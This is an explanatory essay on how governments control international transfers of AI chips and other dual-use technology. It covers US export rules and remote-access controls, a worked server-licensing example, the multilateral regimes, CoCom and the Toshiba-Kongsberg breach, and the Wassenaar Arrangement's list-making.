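# How governments control international transfers of AI and other dual-use technology

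## What technology-transfer controls are and which bodies run them

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Many of them apply to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A machine tool can shape car parts or missile casings, and a rack of AI chips can rank products for an online shop or train a model that helps plan cyberattacks. Since most buyers want these items for ordinary business, governments rarely forbid the trade. They publish a control list, which defines items by technical parameters, and require an export licence when a listed item goes to certain destinations. A licence may cover one shipment or a class of shipments. A licence exception lets an exporter send a listed item without an individual licence if the exporter meets stated conditions.

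For decades governments used these rules mainly to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and conventional arms. Since October 2022 the United States has extended them, in several steps, to the chips that train and run AI models and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. Other supplier countries have adopted some of the same restrictions, and controls now also cover quantum computers.

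### What counts as a transfer

The legal meaning of "export" is much wider than shipping goods abroad. One of the most detailed definitions is in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted covers any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has, in law, exported the design to China. The deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, so the colleague may run finished software without seeing its source code.

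The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a re-export as sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within the same foreign country, even if the item stays in the same building. Technology can be released through a conversation or a look at the equipment. Putting controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can download from is also an export, unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. Giving someone a password is equivalent to giving them whatever it unlocks, if the giver knows they will get that access.

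The rules cover technical help in two ways. Teaching someone to use or make a controlled item usually counts as releasing technology. Americans are also barred from supporting weapons-proliferation projects in any way, including through financing, freight forwarding or sharing publicly available technology.

Outside that ban, the EAR do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research, ordinary university courses or the contents of open patents. Sending or storing unclassified data abroad under end-to-end encryption also does not count as an export, as long as nobody else holds the key and the owner does not deliberately store the data in a country under a US arms embargo.

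Two further rules extend American controls to goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. A German machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of controlled American parts is therefore subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran, but not if shipped to Brazil. For some items the permitted share is zero. The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts.

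Until recently, these controls did not cover remote use of computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy an AI server could rent time on the same model of server in a third country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI), and says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The rule attaches a condition to the hardware rather than redefining remote use as an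 export.

### One sale, question by question

Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order in December 2026 from a data-centre company in Malaysia for one server with eight high-end AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the facts the maker must establish, starting with what the item is.

The server is listed, because American control-list entry 3A090 covers chips above a set performance and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The maker is responsible for classifying it correctly but may ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give. Unlisted goods, such as office chairs, fall into a residual class called EAR99 and seldom need a licence. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, no longer have their own entry. The November 2026 rule removed the one that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 (Morrison Foerster,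 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on its destination. For most items, the exporter looks up the destination on a country chart. For AI servers, the regulations name the destinations directly, and a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which a lawfully exported item passes to an unauthorised user or use. Exporters can still obtain a licence where one is required, but the odds of approval vary by destination and chip. For China, BIS used to presume denial. Since January 2026, it has judged applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case under strict conditions, according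 to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Whether the sale needs a licence depends partly on who will use the server. If the Malaysian company has an American parent, the new requirement for Malaysia does not apply, as long as the exporter meets reporting duties. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, the sale needs a licence wherever the server will be located. Companies had begun to doubt whether this requirement, which dates from November 2023, was still in force after BIS stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed part of it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that new guidance confirmed it still applies. The maker must also check the buyer against the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses.

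The condition on remote access concerns how the customer will use the server. The maker needs a licence if it knows that the server will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP is the measure of computing power that US chip controls use. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, has a TPP of about 127,000, so it takes roughly 95 such servers to pass the threshold. The count covers all the capacity supplied to such companies at the site and at any sites linked to it, so the maker has to know about its customer's customers. The new rule exempts commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops and social networks run.

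A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items, depending on who will use them or for what. Governments adopted such controls because a buyer could otherwise order a machine that falls just short of the listed parameters. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, describes two routes. Either the authorities warn the exporter about a suspicious use, or the exporter learns of one and must tell the authorities. Both routes depend on the authorities or the exporter having good information.

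Licence exceptions generally cannot override the prohibitions that concern bad users and bad uses. For AI hardware, the November rule kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is for companies that make chips and servers and does not help a company that wants to run them. So the Texan maker applies for a licence, and several government departments review the application.

Licensing requirements can still apply after delivery. If the Malaysian company later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers, that change of use needs a licence, even if the present owner took no part in the original sale. Most exporters face lighter requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in the general introduction to its rules that only a "relatively small percentage" of the exports they cover require a licence application.

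### Three layers of bodies

**Multilateral regimes.** Four informal groups of states, none based on a treaty, agree on common control lists. They decide by consensus, and each member then applies the list under its own law. The groups themselves do not issue licences. The membership figures below come from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, and a statement from the chair of the Australia Group (2025) confirms the figure for that group.

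| Regime | Began | What its lists cover | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use items for nuclear programmes | 48 governments |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons precursors, agents and equipment | 42 states and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their components | 35 states |
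| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods, including electronics and computers | 42 states |

The two oldest regimes each arose from a specific alarm about proliferation. Seven nuclear suppliers began to meet after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Their group was largely inactive from 1978 to 1990 and added guidelines for dual-use equipment only in 1992. The Australia Group, which had 15 founding members, followed UN investigations of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, which found that both sides had bought ingredients from Western countries. The seven largest industrialised democracies created the missile regime, whose central rule illustrates how a control list works. Members refuse, in nearly every case, to export a complete system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They decide case by case on systems with the same range but a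 smaller payload, and on many components. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers chips and computers, and its members agree on its lists in the same way.

Members also tell each other about licences they have refused, so that a rejected buyer cannot go to another member unnoticed. The regimes have some influence on non-members as well. Albania, for example, declared in May 2025 that it would follow the Australia Group's lists without joining. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to control exports that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council adopted it after investigators exposed the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had supplied centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution does not cover AI chips as such.

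Several countries important to AI are outside some or all of the four regimes. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia belongs to all except the Australia Group and, as a member of Wassenaar, can veto its decisions. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, belongs to none.

**National licensing authorities.** Only a national government can grant or refuse a licence, and countries house the power in different places.

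- In the United States BIS licenses dual-use exports. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs embargoes, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle nuclear exports.
- In the United Kingdom the Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade, takes applications and draws on advice from the foreign and defence ministries.
- In Japan the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry grants licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.
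- In the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking-machine company ASML, the foreign ministry sets policy and an office of the customs service issues the licences. EU law supplies the common control list.
- In China the Ministry of Commerce licenses dual-use exports under the Export Control Law of 2020.

Governments review foreign investment because a company that cannot buy a controlled technology may try to buy the firm that owns it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and some minority stakes. It can demand conditions, and the president can block a deal, as President Trump did in 2017 when a Chinese-backed fund tried to buy the chip designer Lattice Semiconductor. A 2018 reform linked these reviews to export controls. If a business makes technology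 that would need an export licence for the investor's country, the parties must often notify CFIUS before they close the deal.

Outbound investment can also transfer know-how, because investors bring managers, contacts and advice. Since January 2025, a US Treasury programme has banned some American investments in Chinese firms that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and certain AI systems, and has required notice of others. Investors must determine for themselves which category a deal falls into, because the Treasury does not approve transactions one by one as an export-licensing office does. Britain has reviewed acquisitions under a dedicated statute since 2022, and Japan screens foreign investment under the same act that governs its exports.

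These reviews cover a means of transfer that export licensing can miss, but each country runs its own, and no regime comparable to the four above sets common lists for them.

### Why suppliers need one another

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, make the world's entire supply of a machine. A buyer that worries all three orders 100 a year at $10 million each: 60 from A, 25 from B and 15 from C. Then A bans sales to this buyer. Factories in B can make 30 more machines and those in C 10 more, so the buyer still gets 80. A's firms lose $600 million a year in sales, of which $400 million goes to their competitors. If B spends part of its gain on a new factory that makes the remaining 20, the buyer gets all the machines it wants, and A's firms still lose the sales.

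When B joins the ban, the buyer's supply drops to 25. When C joins too, the buyer is left with only what it can get through middlemen. C's position is awkward because the more complete the others' ban is, the more C can charge for staying out.

A country could block sales of a machine to a buyer more effectively on its own if the other countries that make the machine depended on it for a part they could not replace. It could then forbid them to use that part in machines for the buyer. The de minimis and foreign direct product rules give the United States this leverage over chips, as long as other countries' factories need American tools and software. The leverage also gives those countries a reason to find substitutes.

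The regimes exist to bring in other countries by agreement, but they work by consensus, which is slow. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook chapter *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU adopted the controls anyway. Matched controls are near-identical national rules like these, adopted without a regime's decision. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed restrictions on quantum computers and chip production, as several partners had also done, it noted that US law still required it to seek a listing in the relevant regime. SIPRI found no serious effort in 2025 to dismantle the regimes, even as states worked around them.

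### Five measures

Arrangements as different as a regime, a bilateral deal and a unilateral ban can be compared on five measures.

Coverage of suppliers is the share of the world's capacity to make an item that is in countries applying the control. Market share is a poor substitute because it leaves out spare capacity. In the example, A has 60 per cent of sales, but if its factories are full, it has only 43 per cent of capacity, and its ban fails because suppliers elsewhere can produce more.

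Speed is the time from a government's first proposal to the day the main suppliers' controls take effect. A buyer who expects a restriction can stockpile, and may have several years' worth of machines before a late control takes effect.

Uniformity between countries is the extent to which their governments would make the same decision about the same sale. A common control list only partly achieves this, because each member of a regime makes its own licensing decisions. Two governments can apply identical list entries and still disagree about whether a customer is safe.

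The burden on permitted trade is the cost, delay and uncertainty that controls add to sales the government would allow anyway. The number of licence applications understates this burden. Even if the Texan server maker turned out to need no licence, it would still have to classify its product, trace its customer's ownership and ask who rents the customer's machines.

The fifth measure is how likely the authorities are to detect diversion, which occurs when an item reaches a user or use they did not authorise. They rely on exporters' records, site visits, intelligence and licence refusals reported by other governments. Customs officers can sometimes intercept a server on its way to a forbidden destination, but customs inspections cannot detect a forbidden customer who remotely uses a server in, for example, Malaysia.

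## CoCom, 1949 to 1994: allied governments review each other's sensitive sales

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies reviewed each other's sensitive sales through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). A company in one member country could sell an embargoed item to a communist state only if every other member government consented. No present export control regime goes this far, and some people now propose CoCom as a model for AI.

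### The committee and its lists

The United States, Britain and France planned the committee in secret talks. It began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with those three countries, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany, Canada and Japan, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17.

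CoCom had no treaty and perhaps no written founding agreement. Members had no legal duty to obey its decisions, which each government carried out under its own law. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo and some governments, notably the French, would not acknowledge it in public. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) reported that the Paris office had no nameplate or telephone directory listing. Estimates of its staff range from about a dozen people (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*) to about 30 (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons control).

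The members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They seldom argued about the first two. The industrial list held the dual-use items, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools, and took up most of their time. In the 1970s it had three parts: items under embargo, items that members could sell only in set quantities, and items that they could sell freely if they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The embargoed part grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it to 170 in August 1954, and it had 149 items in 1976.

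Members revised the lists every three or four years. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit proposals at least four months before the talks began, and agreed changes took effect 60 days after members accepted them. Any member could block a change, and members argued for ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet Union before compromising in the mid-1980s. National governments could add further delay. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1990 that the Commerce Department had published one set of agreed changes seven months after they were due to take effect.

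Consensus also made it hard to remove items from the control list. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), an expert panel advising the US government objected that a single country could keep an item listed after the others no longer believed in the control, and that the others would then enforce it half-heartedly. The panel wanted to keep requiring unanimity to add items but not to remove them.

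### One request, from the factory to Paris

A British company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a civilian institute in Moscow in 1977 would first apply to its own government. If British officials supported the sale, they would send CoCom in Paris a request that described the computer, the buyer and the intended use.

Delegates met every week and consulted their governments. In Washington, the request went to the State Department, which took it to a working group with the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments. The CIA advised. The group asked whether the computer suited the stated purpose, who would run it and whether the Soviet Union could buy an equivalent elsewhere. If the departments disagreed, the case went to more senior committees.

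Members had 18 days to decide, with an automatic two-week extension and then weekly extensions if the requesting government allowed them. They could approve the sale, refuse it or approve part of it, for instance by allowing a less powerful machine. Britain issued the licence if no member objected. Otherwise, it could drop the sale or invoke its national interest and go ahead. A State Department official estimated that members invoked national interest to override objections only about 12 times in 30 years.

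A British exporter whose sale had been approved might still need permission from the US government if the computer contained American parts. GAO reported in 1979 that the United States was the only CoCom member that required licences for re-exports, and that other governments thought this implied distrust of their controls.

The Office of Technology Assessment published figures for four years:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Refused, as share of requests |
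|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% |

The low refusal rates understate how much the committee restricted sales. In 1976 governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that the committee approved. Some companies never applied because they expected a refusal. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977, yet it was also the largest applicant, mainly because its companies led the world in computers. None of the 36 requests refused in 1976 was American.

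Nobody seems to have published a full record of waiting times. A presidential task force found in the 1970s that CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to American export cases. GAO examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States held up more of them, and for longer, than any other member. Some American officials did not know the deadlines existed. Europeans suspected that Washington was stalling to help its own companies, but the National Academies panel looked for evidence of this a decade later and found none.

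These figures come from the committee's most permissive period. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to allow the Soviet Union no more exceptions to the general embargo. But from 1985 they let China buy more advanced goods without a full review, up to a threshold known as the "China Green Line", according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

CoCom's members gave a single answer on each sale submitted to them in Paris, but many sales were never submitted because each government decided for itself whether an item was on the list. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then supported the sale, arguing that the Soviets could buy similar presses from France. Wrubel recounts that French companies had exported such machines without asking CoCom. France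 would not admit this, so the committee rejected the American company's request.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of the embargo began in 1979 or 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, for machines that could cut large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to supply four for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could move its cutting tool along nine axes at once to shape complex curves. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls for about $2 million.

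CoCom rules allowed the sale of controls for only two axes, so both companies lied on their export papers. Toshiba Machine declared a simpler model and said it would go to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, points out that customs officers in Japan and Norway had no means of checking the machines. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984. Lawyers Toshiba later hired to investigate told The Christian Science Monitor that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised the sale.

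In the usual account, the case came to light when Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, who had lost his job and tried to get money for his silence, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. A year later senior American officials flew to Tokyo with details, but Japan remained evasive and opened a full investigation only after the US defence secretary contacted his Japanese counterpart directly. Norway heard about the case in January 1987 and was sceptical at first, since earlier American accusations had come to nothing. Its police confirmed the story that spring and later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to a police report covered in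 the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban all imports from both groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration and large American companies that bought Toshiba parts opposed the ban. A September 1987 statement argued that the real problem lay in the allies' national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress settled on a narrower penalty in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. For three years, with some exceptions, the act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and barred both companies and their parents from US government contracts.

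Japan and Norway had meanwhile taken their own measures. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and the Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. It also raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. It proposed to extend the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten, to enlarge its licensing staff, then six officials, by about 50 per cent, and to warn customs officers of planned exports so they could check shipments. A year after the scandal, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported much stricter enforcement in Japan.

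Accounts differ on how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. One Pentagon official said that they had advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. Wicken listed reasons to doubt that the machines mattered so much: Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1960s, much of their noise came from the engines, and Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand. On this view, the machines mainly let the shipyard make good propellers faster. The US navy secretary put much of the blame on a spy ring that had told Moscow how the Americans tracked its submarines.

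### Why members complied

In *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson gave the simplest explanation for why Western Europe cooperated with the embargo: it depended on American money. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, a US law of 1951, threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods.

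The political scientist Michael Mastanduno disagreed in *Economic Containment* (1992). He argued that European governments accepted a broad embargo mainly because the Korean War frightened them, and pressed for a narrower one as the fear eased. His account fits the figures better, since American aid fell by more than 60 per cent between 1949 and 1952 while the embargo list more than tripled. Washington also never used the Battle Act's penalty, but that proves little, because a threat that works need not be carried out. The historian Ian Jackson, in *The Economic Cold War* (2001), moves still further from the idea of American command by giving Britain a large part in shaping the embargo and in winning the cuts of 1954.

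After the aid ended, Washington could still put pressure on allies that needed American technology. In the mid-1970s a West German company planned to build a nuclear power station in Kaliningrad, and the United States and Britain objected in CoCom. West Germany imported enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing it. The project ended in 1976, officially because of a dispute over electricity for West Berlin. Washington had less influence over countries that did not need American exports. When it tried in 1962 to stop sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, it went through NATO because it knew Britain would block the plan in CoCom. West Germany cancelled its contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not follow. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline about a year late and expanded its own pipe industry.

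By 1979 American aid had long ceased to matter, but governments stayed in CoCom, partly for reasons that had little to do with Washington. West German officials thought Japan would be less careful without the committee, and the list gave Japan an excuse to refuse when a communist neighbour asked for something sensitive. Companies watched their foreign rivals for cheating. The National Academies panel concluded in 1987 that nobody in the alliance seriously disputed the military threat from Soviet purchases of advanced technology, however much governments quarrelled over particular goods. Mastanduno adds that the committee worked best when the United States asked for controls with a clear military purpose and applied them strictly to its own exporters, neither of which it did consistently in the 1970s.

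### How much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union

Adler-Karlsson thought the embargo had done little to hold back the Soviet economy or military. European and Japanese officials were nearly as doubtful in 1979. Asked whether things would be different without CoCom, they generally answered "yes, but not much", because they would have controlled weapons anyway and the Soviet Union had little to sell in return for Western machines. The 1987 panel was more favourable, calling the committee "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" after the reforms of the early 1980s. However, the panel was judging the controls rather than measuring Soviet technology.

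Soviet spying provides mixed evidence on whether the embargo worked. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that some 5,000 Soviet military research projects had benefited from Western technology. The Soviet government would hardly have paid thousands of agents and middlemen to get goods it could easily buy, so the embargo must have made them more expensive, but it did not keep the technology out. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the embargo from the trouble Soviet factories had in using the technology they acquired.

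The gaps in the system were better documented. CIA analysts thought its greatest weakness was that it relied on exporters to report their own sales. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the listed goods and never joined, though both cooperated informally. By the 1980s newly industrialising countries could make some of the goods too. Members agreed to seek these countries' help, but the National Academies found in 1991 that some governments were reluctant to negotiate. They also found that most rarely restricted sales of listed dual-use goods to non-communist countries. A buyer could order through one of these countries and have the goods sent on.

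### Why members dissolved it

After the revolutions of 1989 removed their common enemy, members agreed in June 1990 to replace the industrial list with a shorter "core list" and to ease sales to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. They soon wanted the countries they had targeted as partners, because weapons and know-how could now leak out of the old Soviet bloc as well as into it. In November 1992 they met those governments in a new forum, which offered countries wider access to sensitive goods if they set up adequate controls of their own, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

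CoCom's members could not easily treat Russia as both a partner and a target of their export controls. In April 1993 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to remove obstacles to Russian purchases of advanced technology, and in November the 17 members began to negotiate a replacement for CoCom. They closed CoCom on 31 March 1994, before agreeing on a replacement, and promised to keep their national controls in the meantime. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, followed in December 1995. It admitted Russia and gave no member a veto over another's sales.

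## The Wassenaar Arrangement: shared lists agreed by consensus

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted much of CoCom's list in 1996 but did not give the Arrangement CoCom's power to block a sale. The Arrangement's dual-use list covers electronics and computers, so it is the natural place for an international control on AI chips. Every addition to the list requires the consent of all members, including Russia, which was once a target of CoCom's embargo.

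### The 1996 design

CoCom's 17 members negotiated its successor with six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without belonging to it, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. Russia and four central European states entered the talks in September 1995. The first plenary, in April 1996, stopped without agreement, and members agreed on the founding rules in July. The 33 founders began applying the new lists that November. Nine more countries have joined since, most recently India in December 2017. China is not a member.

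The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), requires consensus for all decisions, including the admission of new members. Members must control everything on two lists, one for arms and one for dual-use items, but each government has "sole responsibility" for granting or refusing licences. Members also promised that the Arrangement would not target any state or group of states and would not impede genuine civilian trade.

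Unlike CoCom's members, Wassenaar's members cannot veto one another's exports. In 2018, for example, the Dutch company ASML received a Chinese order for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence. The United States could have objected in Paris under CoCom's rules, but under Wassenaar's it had no formal say and had to lobby the Dutch government, as the South China Morning Post's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) recounts.

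Members cannot veto each other's exports, but they have a duty to report on exports to non-members only. The detail required depends on how sensitive the item is. The dual-use list has more than 1,000 items, according to a chapter by the Arrangement's secretariat in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. Some of these also appear on a "sensitive" list, and a few of those on a "very sensitive" one.

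| Item | Refused licences | Granted licences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dual-use items | Totals, twice a year | No regular report |
| Sensitive and very sensitive items | Each refusal, within 60 days | Totals, twice a year |

If Sweden refuses to let a company sell a sensitive sonar to a buyer in a non-member country, it must tell the other members within 60 days. If Italy approves an essentially identical sale within three years, it must tell them within 60 days of the approval, but the sonar may already have left by then. Sweden can complain, but Italy has broken no rule. Members keep these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often one country makes a sale that another has refused.

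### From a proposal to national law

Only a member government can propose a change to the lists, though the idea often comes from a company that wants its product removed or a defence ministry that has noticed a gap. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the yearly cycle as it worked in the early 2010s:

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| A government circulates its proposal | Early March |
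| The Experts Group, made up of members' technical specialists, meets for two weeks and polls members on each proposal | June |
| Working groups and pairs of governments negotiate the wording | Summer |
| The Experts Group meets again and passes agreed texts to the plenary | Autumn |
| The plenary adopts them | December |
| Governments change their own law | From no delay to about a year |

The proposing government has to argue that the item matters to military capability, that non-members do not supply it, that governments can control it in practice and that no other regime already covers it. It must also define the item precisely. Under the drafting guidelines, members should use technical parameters that industry knows and avoid entries that depend on what a buyer will do with the item.

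The Experts Group handled about 60 proposals in an average year. A successful proposal takes at least nine months to reach adoption, and a contested one can take three years or more. By unwritten custom, a government withdraws and rewrites a proposal that has failed for three years.

The last stage varies most in length. Countries that apply the Wassenaar lists directly need no extra time. In the United States, BIS put the December 2014 decisions into law in less than six months with *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). Its main rule on the December 2018 decisions, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020), took 21 months. The European Commission announced its update for the 2025 decisions in September 2026, nine months after the plenary, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls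 on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

These delays matter most for computers. In the 1990s a change took around two years to get from proposal to national law, and in that time the performance of a typical computer was likely to double. Members therefore had to guess how fast ordinary computers would be by the time a new threshold applied. The threshold was set in "composite theoretical performance", a measure that officials had invented for CoCom's computer controls and that Wassenaar inherited. No company used it, so manufacturers had to take extra measurements to find out whether they needed a licence.

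### The controls on "intrusion software"

In December 2013 members added controls on systems that monitor internet traffic and on tools for breaking into computers and phones. European companies had sold such surveillance technology to governments that used it against dissidents.

The second control defines "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and also to either extract or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. Members listed the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with spyware on their phone would not be exporting a controlled item.

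The EU's version took effect at the end of 2014. In the United States, BIS published a draft rule for comment in May 2015. Security researchers objected that the definition also described their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that an attacker could use the flaw. Explaining to the phone's manufacturer abroad how the exploit works could count as exporting controlled technology, and under the deemed-export rule, so could explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Researchers also pointed out that teams responding to an attack share such details across borders within hours, which leaves no time for a licence application.

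Redrafting the technical parameters was unlikely to fix the problem easily. A spyware company and a firm that tests its clients' defences may use nearly identical tools, and differ mainly in whether the owner of the target device has agreed. It is hard to separate the two with a list that avoids judging how an item is used.

In March 2016 the US government accepted that members had to renegotiate the text, according to NTI. The Experts Group reconsidered the entry, and in December 2017 the plenary adopted a narrower version. The new version exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw to those who can fix it, or to respond to a cyberattack. It also controlled operating tools only if they command or deliver intrusion software, and excluded ordinary software updates.

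BIS published the American rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. For most of that time, a European company needed a licence under this entry for products that an American competitor could export without one, although both governments had agreed to the same text. The episode also showed a weakness in how members draft controls. They negotiate in confidence, and many of the people who understood the problem studied the wording only after members had adopted it. Members did eventually correct the mistake by consensus, including Russia.

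### List-making since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia joined the other members in agreeing to new chip controls. The plenary listed software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced processors, and two materials for high-power electronics. *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes how the United States adopted these entries.

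The first detailed reports of a block concern 2023. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook by Brockmann and Héau, reports that Russia stopped American proposals on certain quantum technologies. Its source is a public talk by Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS. The Netherlands planned to propose its new controls on chipmaking machines, but the Dutch trade minister expected Russia to block them. In 2024 the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, spoke more generally of controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia" (Export Compliance Daily, *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, 2024). According to SIPRI, several further additions failed in 2025 because of a Russian veto.

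Most of this evidence comes from governments that oppose Russia, and members publish no record of their votes or debates. But officials in Washington, The Hague and Brussels gave compatible accounts, and none had an obvious reason to invent a block that made their own policies harder to carry out. Russia may not have been the only obstacle, however. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, the yearbook's chapter on 2022, Brockmann expected the talks on quantum technology, 3D printing and drone jamming to need more time regardless of tensions between Russia and the West. The tactic was not new either. *Revising Export Control Lists* mentions several states that had vetoed all changes in a given year to make a wider political point.

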